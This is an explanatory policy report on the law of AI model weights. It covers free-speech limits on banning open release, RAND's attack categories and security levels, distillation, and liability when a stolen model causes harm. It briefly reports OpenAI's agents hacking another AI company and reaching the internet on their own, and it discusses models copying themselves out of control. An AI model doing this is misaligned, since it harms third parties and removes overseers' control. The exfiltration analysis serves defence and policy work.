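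Under this approach, a developer challenging a ban would have to explain what its weights communicate. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files did or expressed, so the court never decided whether gun files are speech. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates, or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices had not yet announced whether they would hear the case.

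Other AI cases from 2026 are less relevant to weights. Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June over the export order that had cut off access to Fable 5, but that order concerned a hosted model (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes a free speech victory, but the case concerned the company's own speech.

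### The argument from what models write

The Abundance Institute told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The best argument for this view concerns a model's output more than its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and guardrails. If so, banning a model's weights would remove one way for people to read its output and one way for its developer to publish those editorial choices.

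Rozenshtein accepts part of this. A video game's object code isn't speech, but that wouldn't allow the government to ban the game, and a restriction on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. But he thought most users didn't need the weights, because they used closed models or used models through the cloud. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Many American companies have since come to rely on open models, and someone who wants an answer that every hosted model refuses to give may need the weights.

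Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when ChatGPT produces a paragraph. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks many chatbot outputs are protected, but reports that the first court to face the question was "not prepared" to call them speech. The case settled without a final ruling on the question.

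Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, which seems the most convincing. It describes AI systems as tools that people can use for expression or for other purposes, such as designing proteins. Tools for expression get some protection, though less than speech does. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. On this view, Congress couldn't forbid models that criticise the government, but it could restrict models that break into computer networks.

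### What the government would have to show

Even if a court decided that weights were speech, it could still uphold a restriction on publishing them. The standard of review, or how strong a justification the court requires, would depend on whether the law targeted the model's function or the content of its output.

| How a court sees the law | Standard of review | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
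| It restricts a functional object, not speech | Rational basis | A legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to it |
| It restricts speech, but because of what the code does | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| It restricts speech because of what it says | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored law |

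Courts uphold most laws under the rational-basis test and strike down most under strict scrutiny. The Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001). It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

Harris gave the committee two examples that would probably fare differently under these tests. A law against publishing a model that carries out malware attacks targets function, since the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading the model's output. But a model that writes bioweapon instructions causes harm by informing a reader, and a law that restricts it for that reason looks much more like a law about content. Mark and Scher expect safety rules on biological threats may well have to pass strict scrutiny. Harris's analogy could therefore work against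 him in an American court, because a publisher's claim to protection gets stronger as the model more closely resembles a published recipe.

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would help the government defend limits on publishing weights, because it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output. It would help less if the law also exempted models that couldn't produce output on certain subjects, since that exemption would depend on content.

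Mark and Scher think a law aimed at biological weapons could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States, so a court might also accept an AI harm that hasn't happened yet as grounds for a law. But the law in Holder covered help given to particular groups or under their direction, and left people free to speak independently. Publishing weights for the whole world is closer to independent speech.

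The government would also have to show that its restriction achieved something. Evidence on marginal risk, including what attackers can already get from Chinese models, would therefore matter in court as well as in Congress.

Laws that only require disclosure are easier to defend under the First Amendment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported in March that a court had found a California law on disclosing training data probably constitutional under the First Amendment because it applied to commercial speech. Similar reasoning might help California's SB 53, though publishing a plan for avoiding catastrophe is less obviously commercial speech than describing a product's training data.

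### Stopping publication in advance

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it happens. Under a criminal ban, someone can still publish and then defend the decision at trial, but a prior restraint keeps the public from ever seeing the material. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", which it failed to do.

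In 1979, at the government's request, a federal court in Wisconsin blocked The Progressive, a political magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The court reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. Some months later a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court reviewed the decision.

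The Progressive case suggests that a court might block the release of an extremely dangerous model, particularly since weights can't be recalled once published. But everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They doubted that courts would accept a prior restraint on AI research without hard evidence. The British tests on Zero Energy would now give the government better evidence about hacking, though only from a simulated network. The Progressive case ended with somebody else publishing first, and a case about weights might end the same way.

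### Speech safeguards in a licensing law

A licensing law for open release would be a prior restraint if weights were speech. Courts sometimes allow licences for speech, but with conditions. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for approving films partly because a cinema might wait months for a court's decision. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from that case and later ones: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A content-neutral licensing law could meet fewer of these requirements and still be constitutional.

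Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, but they similarly advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection to avoid losing in court later. This advice is sensible because Congress can write deadlines into a bill now, whereas the courts may take years to classify weights, and a law without safeguards might fail in court just when the government needed it.

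Suppose a regulator had 30 days to test Heron before its developer could post the weights. To refuse permission, the regulator would have to go to court by the thirtieth day, and a judge would have to rule within another 30 days. If the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could publish. Most developers could tolerate a two-month delay, but this schedule leaves little time for the fine-tuning tests that an open model needs, and a missed deadline could put a dangerous model out of anyone's control.

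The FRONTIER Act's hearings and written reasons would satisfy some of these requirements, but a judge who regarded weights as speech might find the wait of up to 45 days to get to court too long.

Putting the burden of proof on the government would also reverse Harris's proposal. Uncertainty about a model's abilities, such as OpenAI's about Astra's hacking ability, would then favour publication. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer to supply test results and the regulator to use them to prove that the model is dangerous.

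### Canada's test

Canadian courts would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech, because the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects almost any non-violent activity that tries to convey meaning. The Supreme Court of Canada has suggested that even parking a car could qualify if the driver did it as a protest. The government can still restrict expression if it meets the test from R. v. Oakes (1986). It must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the law has a pressing and substantial purpose, that the restriction is rationally connected to that purpose and limits expression as little as reasonably possible, and that the law's benefits outweigh the harm to expression. Preventing mass casualties would easily count as a pressing purpose. The government would find it harder to show that a ban on publishing weights limits expression as little as reasonably possible, because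 a developer could argue that testing or staged release would protect the public nearly as well. The government's best reply would be that published weights can't be recalled if testers missed something.

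## How are model weights stolen, and what would protect them?

A law on open release applies to a developer that chooses to publish its model's weights. But a thief who copies the weights of a closed model can run them in secret, sell them or post them for anyone to download, and the developer can't get them back. This risk is partly why Harris wanted Canada's law to cover research and development.

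### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

RAND, an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This spending on chips, data and staff produces a file, and anyone who copies the file gets the benefit without paying to develop the model.

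A thief also needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), but neither is much of an obstacle. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND thought the architecture would be harder to protect than the weights, because many employees have to know it and a single engineer can memorize it.

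*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards and redistribute it, and that a rival country could wipe out years of another country's lead by stealing its model. A criminal might want to sell copies, but a government would probably keep its copy secret.

The size of the file gives defenders some help. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is nothing special in a data centre, it would leave in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take about nine days, which gives a security team a reasonable chance of noticing. (A thief willing to lose some quality could compress the weights to half a byte each and halve these times.)

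Developers can protect weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. If the limit is built into the hardware, it works even against a thief who has got past every other defence unnoticed.

The limit needn't get in the way of ordinary use, because text is tiny compared with weights. A token takes about four bytes, so 10 megabits per second is enough to send 50 tokens a second to each of about 6,000 people, which would be plenty for a lab's own researchers. But a public chatbot serving a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic could take the whole terabyte in six days.

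The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each view may be true of different data centres. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses the harder case by checking a model's answers for signs of hidden data. The check is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

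### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing employees' passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access-control system itself
- going around the main security system, for instance by finding a less protected copy
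- attacking features peculiar to AI systems
- eavesdropping on data or reaching isolated networks
- getting physical access to the machines
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or blackmailing people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. A developer has to defend against all nine categories, because even excellent software security won't stop a bribed technician from stealing the weights.

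RAND also sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it. Companies, researchers and governments now commonly use this scale.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, records of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
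| SL3 | Crime syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Independent layers of security help because the attacker's chances of getting through each one multiply. If an attacker has a one-in-four chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is 1 in 16, through four 1 in 256, and through eight about 1 in 65,000. But if one administrator holds the keys to all eight, an attacker who recruits that person faces only one layer.

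A defence that usually works can still fail against repeated attempts. If it stops 95 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND's fourth class of attacker includes countries that can run more than 100 such operations a year, though not all against the same company.

AI agents can now carry out intrusions themselves. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked another AI company. Attackers with little skill may therefore become more dangerous than RAND assumed in its scale.

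The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 should include, but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A law that simply required SL4 would therefore make a disputed checklist legally binding. RAND offered the lists as guidance rather than a complete standard.

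They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the number tends to be high because training a large model takes many teams, and many of their members end up with access. SL3's restricted software is a sensible compromise, since most researchers need to run a model, test it or train it further, and few need to copy the file.

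### Where companies stand

Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the public evidence reasonably well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. It also notes that intruders got into Microsoft's email systems, even though Microsoft spends far more on security than most AI companies can.

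If the speaker is right, labs still can't withstand a sustained campaign by a state, as Harris warned in 2023. Stopping a state's routine operations requires security level 4 (SL4), and stopping its highest-priority operations requires SL5.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. Since March 2025, a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has been working out how to make it possible, with help from security staff at the frontier labs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

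Under the draft, a lab would train and study its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in a smaller "enclave" within that network, which would be housed in a single building and run only approved code. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave the enclave, and staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. The lab would ban phones and other wireless devices from the secure areas, and nobody would enter them alone.

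Much of this work has to start years ahead. A company can't quickly rebuild a data centre to the standards of an intelligence agency. Ideally, weights would stay encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that is using them, an approach called confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it but said in 2024 that it was not ready for production. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers' security plans generally don't cover attackers who can physically open the machine. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs would have to persuade chipmakers to start now.

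There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what SL5 would cost, and construction and guards may be the smaller part of it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap on data might prevent labs from training one model across several sites, which some would find very hard to accept. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The most controversial measures among RAND's experts were those expected to slow people down.

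A lab that adopted these measures alone would fall behind its rivals, as it would if it paused alone. This is a fairly good argument for requiring the measures by law.

The SL5 draft mainly addresses a lab whose models are valuable because they do AI research inside the company. A network with no outside connection can't serve millions of customers, and RAND called for more research into how a model on public sale could meet SL5. For now, the strongest protection is therefore more practical before a model's release than after it, but AIDA didn't cover the period before release.

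### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known loss of model weights was a leak, not a break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced its first LLaMA model and offered the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Thousands of people soon had the files, but nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

RAND says that LLaMA, one of the most capable models of its time, leaked irreversibly, and that arguably one other such model did too. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model circulating online was his company's and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so tighter security at its own offices would not have prevented either leak.

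The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it evidently treats LLaMA as a leak rather than a theft. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. People would notice if a criminal posted a stolen frontier model online, but a government could run one on its own computers perhaps without anyone else noticing, including the developer.

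The leading criminal case concerns other AI secrets, and the Justice Department doesn't mention weights in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department says Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large models. At the time, he was secretly working with one Chinese technology company and founding another, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

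A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year and has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, and he is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

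The evidence that Ding took the documents is strong, but the case is little evidence of how well Google guards its weights. It does show how long an insider can keep copying files at one of the world's most capable technology companies. A limit on outgoing traffic wouldn't have stopped him. Even at a generous 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages would pass through a 10-megabit connection in under three minutes. The case also shows that criminal law is an uncertain deterrent, at least for someone who can move abroad. Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison, but Ding got less than one year in total.

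### Distillation takes answers, not weights

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 and collected billions of tokens in reply, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

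Distillation uses a model's answers and does not involve copying its weights file, though people often call it stealing a model. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, an April 2026 article in the Washington Examiner, described foreign groups as "cracking into" American networks, which suggests a break-in, but the White House memo it drew on was about distillation.

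A thief gets the original model with all its abilities, including any that the developer trained it to refuse to use. A company that distils a model gets an imitation, and needs its own model and the computing power to train it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged in the April memo that distilled models don't match the originals' full capabilities. Distilled models should also learn less about subjects the original refuses to discuss, so distillation is probably a less direct route to a dangerous ability than theft. Distillation is still a serious commercial problem for the American companies, and it can help rivals catch up sooner.

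RAND's 38 methods include distillation, because its study covered mimicking a model as well as copying it. But most of the defences in the higher security levels would do little to stop distillation. The attacker collects the model's outputs through the same service that paying customers use, and a billion tokens of output is only about four gigabytes of text, 1/250 the size of the trillion-parameter model above.

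Distillation is also hard to spot. Lawfare reports that Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a keen programmer could easily reach. The agencies said that the Chinese companies spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and switched routes when a developer blocked them. They recommend that developers share information about suspicious customers and alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation. As eSecurity Planet points out, a large business's use of a model can look much the same, so a developer that acts on volume alone will punish some honest customers.

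Stealing weights and distilling a model also differ legally. Copying a company's secret weights without permission would very probably be theft of trade secrets. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, citing the agencies' own advisory, that distillation is a normal research technique. The agencies object to the use of fake accounts and the evasion of developers' controls. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day, saying that they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is widely used and neutral. The ministry's description of distillation is correct as far as it goes, but it doesn't answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

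A law that makes developers guard their weights would therefore do almost nothing about distillation.

### What the law now requires

A legal duty to protect weights could require a result (that nobody steals them), a level of security, or a published plan. None of the three sets of rules compared here requires a result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. All of them included security measures except a proposal by Anthropic, an omission the paper called surprising.

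| Rules | What a developer must do to protect weights | Kind of duty | When it must report a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Meet a security goal that covers at least outside criminals and insiders | A level of security | Within 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Publish its practices for securing unreleased weights, and follow them | A published plan | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
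| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Publish and carry out a plan with reasonable protections | A published plan that must meet a general standard | Within 72 hours, if the theft clearly raises the risk of critical harm |

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. A signatory must state which attackers its defences should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which corresponds roughly to SL3. It must also consider any other attackers it expects. For a leading lab, these ought to include foreign governments, but the code leaves much of that judgment to the company. A developer that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show in some other way that its security is adequate.

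The European duty covers models still in the laboratory and lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, because nobody needs to steal it.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own level of security. A large company could comply with the law by publishing and following a plan that would stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service trying to copy its best model. Publication puts some pressure on companies, since customers, journalists and rival labs can compare their plans. But published plans can't be very detailed, because attackers can read them too.

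The RAISE Act lies between the two. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a developer's plan must describe "reasonable" technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access. A court could therefore find a plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it, although "reasonable" is a much vaguer standard than protection against a named class of attacker. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The March 2026 amendments may have narrowed its security and theft-reporting duties, though CSIS still gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

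The reporting rules differ in what triggers a report, as well as in the deadline. Suppose a developer learns on a Monday that a spy has copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model, and nobody has been hurt yet. The European code requires the developer to report the theft by Saturday. The December version of RAISE requires a report by Thursday, but only if the theft is clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. SB 53 doesn't require a report until the stolen weights lead to someone's death or injury.

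California's rule seems badly designed for theft. An early report would give defenders time to prepare, as the lag before an open release does, and would let the government look for the stolen copy. Most of that time has gone by the time somebody has died. Some threshold may be justified, since a rule covering all unauthorised access would require reports about employees who had opened the wrong folder. But a rule could exclude those cases and still require a report whenever a complete set of weights leaves the company's control.

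A duty to guarantee that nobody steals the weights would be simple to state, but it would penalise a developer that had taken every available precaution and still had its weights stolen by a billion-dollar operation. Requiring a particular level of security is fairer, but the regulator would need inspectors who understand how intelligence agencies work and can examine the defences without creating another way for thieves to get in.

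California nearly imposed such a duty in 2024 through SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to put reasonable protections in place before training a covered model. Those protections would have had to suit the model's risks and take account of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and patient attackers, many of whom work for states. This requirement was much closer to what Harris had asked Canada for than anything in SB 53.

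## Who should pay when a stolen model causes harm?

Suppose a gang steals the weights of Heron, the imaginary frontier model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a chain of hospitals. Patients die, and the hospitals lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The gang is to blame, but the police may never find it, and it probably couldn't afford to compensate everyone. If the thief were a foreign government, it would be immune from most lawsuits. The developer could pay far more than the gang, though it didn't carry out the attack.

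Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, raised this problem in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a month before Harris testified in Ottawa. Arnold warned that courts may treat a criminal's acts as "intervening causes", which break the legal link between a developer's carelessness and the harm. Victims would then have nobody to sue except people with little money. Arnold added that the law is unclear about what developers must do to secure their models.

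### When a thief uses someone else's property

Courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes. They make exceptions when a defendant has created an obvious opportunity for a particular crime, and some of the best-known cases concern drivers who left their keys in the vehicle.

In Ross v. Hartman (1943), a driver broke a traffic rule by leaving the key in a truck parked in a Washington alley. Somebody drove off in it and ran a person over, and a federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable because the rule was there to protect the public. California's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in Richards v. Stanley (1954), which involved a stolen car. San Francisco had a similar rule, but it stated that a violation should have no bearing on civil lawsuits. A legislature that requires labs to guard their weights should therefore specify whether victims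 can rely on a violation in court.

Ten years later, in Hergenrether v. East, the California court ruled for people injured by a thief in a stolen two-ton truck. The original driver had left it overnight in a rough part of town with the keys inside. The court reasoned that a truck that size is harder to control than a car and does more damage. By that reasoning, a lab that leaves a very dangerous model poorly guarded should find it harder to avoid liability by blaming the thief.

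Canadian victims would have to distinguish their case from Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J. (2018). Two teenagers who had been drinking took an unlocked car from an Ontario garage, found the keys in the ashtray and crashed, leaving the passenger with a severe brain injury. A jury put 37 percent of the blame on the garage. The Supreme Court of Canada overturned the garage's liability because the evidence showed that it should have foreseen a theft, but not that it should have foreseen a thief driving dangerously and hurting someone. A frontier developer would struggle to use this defence, since the leading companies publish long assessments of how criminals might misuse their models.

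A lawsuit over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing would help a developer more. The bombers used fertiliser as an ingredient, and victims sued a fertiliser maker. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because it regarded the bombing as a separate cause. The bombers had bought their fertiliser, so the case didn't involve a failure to prevent theft. But a court might still see a resemblance to Heron, which also has many harmless uses and plays no part in a crime until somebody chooses to use it for one.

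### Explosives and floods

All these suits depended on someone's carelessness. Under strict liability, the hospitals would not have to prove that Heron's developer was careless. The closest precedent involves explosives.

In December 1973, four young men broke into an explosives storehouse outside Anchorage and set a charge, apparently to hide a theft they had committed there a day or two earlier. About 80,000 pounds of explosives went off, damaging buildings more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska held the two companies responsible for the storehouse liable without finding that they had been careless.

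The companies argued that the thieves' crime relieved them of liability. The judges replied that a later act relieves a defendant of liability only if it is "highly extraordinary" that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. The companies knew that intruders had broken into their stores at least six times before. The judges also thought that a business that creates a danger for profit should bear the loss, rather than strangers with no connection to it.

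That reasoning applies well to a lab that keeps a dangerous model for profit and knows that spies want it. But the judges also relied on the fact that the harm was an explosion at the storage site, which is exactly the danger of storing explosives. The case would have been harder if the thieves had carried the dynamite away and blown up a bank, and stolen weights are more like that because they nearly always cause harm away from the lab.

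States also disagree about explosives. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, applies strict liability to people who use explosives but not to those who make, store or transport them, and it doesn't cover firearms. By analogy, a New Mexico court might require the hospitals to prove that Heron's developer had been careless.

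The Alaska judges thought more than a century of decisions had settled the rule for explosives, but accepted that a new kind of hazard may need a fuller analysis. The usual test has six factors, and for frontier models they point in different directions:

- **The degree of risk.** Experts disagree about it, and there is no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights.
- **The severity of the harm.** It could be enormous.
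- **Whether reasonable care can remove the risk.** It can't if the thief is a leading state, which favours strict liability.
- **How common the activity is.** Millions of people use these models, but very few companies train them.
- **Whether the place is suitable.** This hardly matters for a file that can do harm anywhere.
- **The activity's value to the community.** Developers would argue that it is very high.

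A judge could reasonably decide either way, so a company can't know today whether strict liability applies to it.

In England and Canada, strict liability for dangerous things comes mainly from Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land for an unusual purpose must pay if it escapes. But in Rickards v. Lothian (1913) an unknown person blocked a washbasin on the fourth floor of a building and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock two floors below. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held that the building's owner was not liable for a stranger's malicious act. (It also thought that supplying water to a washbasin was an ordinary use of a building.)

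A thief who takes model weights is a stranger in this sense, so Heron's developer would have a good defence in those countries. The defence fails if the defendant should have guarded against the stranger. In 1936 the Privy Council made a gas company in Edmonton pay for a hotel that burned down after the city's sewer works had damaged a gas main, because the company should have been watching the works. The hospitals' claim would therefore again depend on whether the developer had been careless.

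### Changing the rule by statute

Arnold gave Congress two options. It could make developers strictly liable for harm from the "malicious use of exfiltrated systems and open-sourced weights" ("exfiltrated" means copied out without permission), or it could create a legal duty to keep weights secure. Under strict liability, the hospitals would win once they had proved that the stolen model caused their losses. A security duty would help them only if the developer had broken it and Congress let victims sue over it.

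Arnold cited the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights as evidence that companies' existing security habits weren't good enough, but acknowledged that even very careful security will sometimes fail. Congress could soften strict liability by limiting it to the largest companies or by letting developers apply for a safe harbour. At the very least, Arnold wanted leading developers to be required to maintain adequate security, with an expert agency keeping the requirements up to date.

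Arnold also recommended that developers be strictly liable for harm from a model that copies itself out of their control. There would be no thief to blame in that case, and developers should not be able to avoid liability by blaming the model. Such an escape seemed remote in 2023, but less so after OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own in 2026.

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute published for state legislatures in July 2026, would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer's security was good enough to stop people stealing the weights. This stretches the usual meaning of a defect, since poor security at a dealership doesn't make a stolen car defective, but it would give the hospitals a clear argument.

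The developer could escape liability by proving that someone else altered the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Developers know that thieves can remove safeguards, so this exception wouldn't help Heron's developer much. Following a regulation or an industry standard wouldn't be a complete defence either.

The bill also makes everyone who helped cause the harm liable for all of it. If a customer's employee leaked the weights, as happened to Mistral, the hospitals could collect the full amount from whichever liable company could pay. The companies would then argue over how much each owed.

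Product liability normally covers things that a business has sold or supplied, and a model stolen from the laboratory has been neither sold nor supplied. The bill relies on each state's existing doctrines, so a court might decide that the bill doesn't cover an unreleased model. The duty to keep test results and logs has a similar gap because its six-year term starts at deployment or release. Drafters could fix both problems by adding a sentence about models that the developer hasn't released.

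The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley in September 2025, is even less suited to theft. It makes a developer strictly liable if a system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "at the time of sale or distribution", even if the developer took every possible care. The bill covers foreseeable misuse, but a theft is neither a sale nor a distribution by the developer. It also covers carelessness in designing a system or warning users about it, but that doesn't obviously include carelessness in guarding a server.

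Victims might get round this if another law required developers to protect weights. The bill would treat a product as defective if it broke a safety law, at least for the risks that law aimed to reduce, so victims could try to use the violation to prove a defect. National Law Review (2025) questioned the bill's fairness because it would allow suits over harm that happened before it became law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, still showed it in committee in June 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

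California has moved away from liability. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages as well as fines, so a developer that neglected the bill's security requirements could have owed damages after a disastrous theft. When Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025, he summed up the change as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The law still lets victims bring an ordinary negligence suit against a developer and use its published security plan as evidence.

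The LessWrong essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes holding whoever deploys an AI responsible for its actions, as if they had acted themselves. That rule would fit cases where a company's own agents hack someone, but it would do little for the hospitals, because the deployer in their case was the gang that ran Heron.

### What would persuade a company to pay for security?

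Suppose a theft would do $10 billion of harm to other people, and a developer can cut the yearly chance of one from 5 percent to 1 percent by spending $200 million a year on security. Expected harm would fall from $500 million a year to $100 million, so the $200 million would save society $400 million a year.

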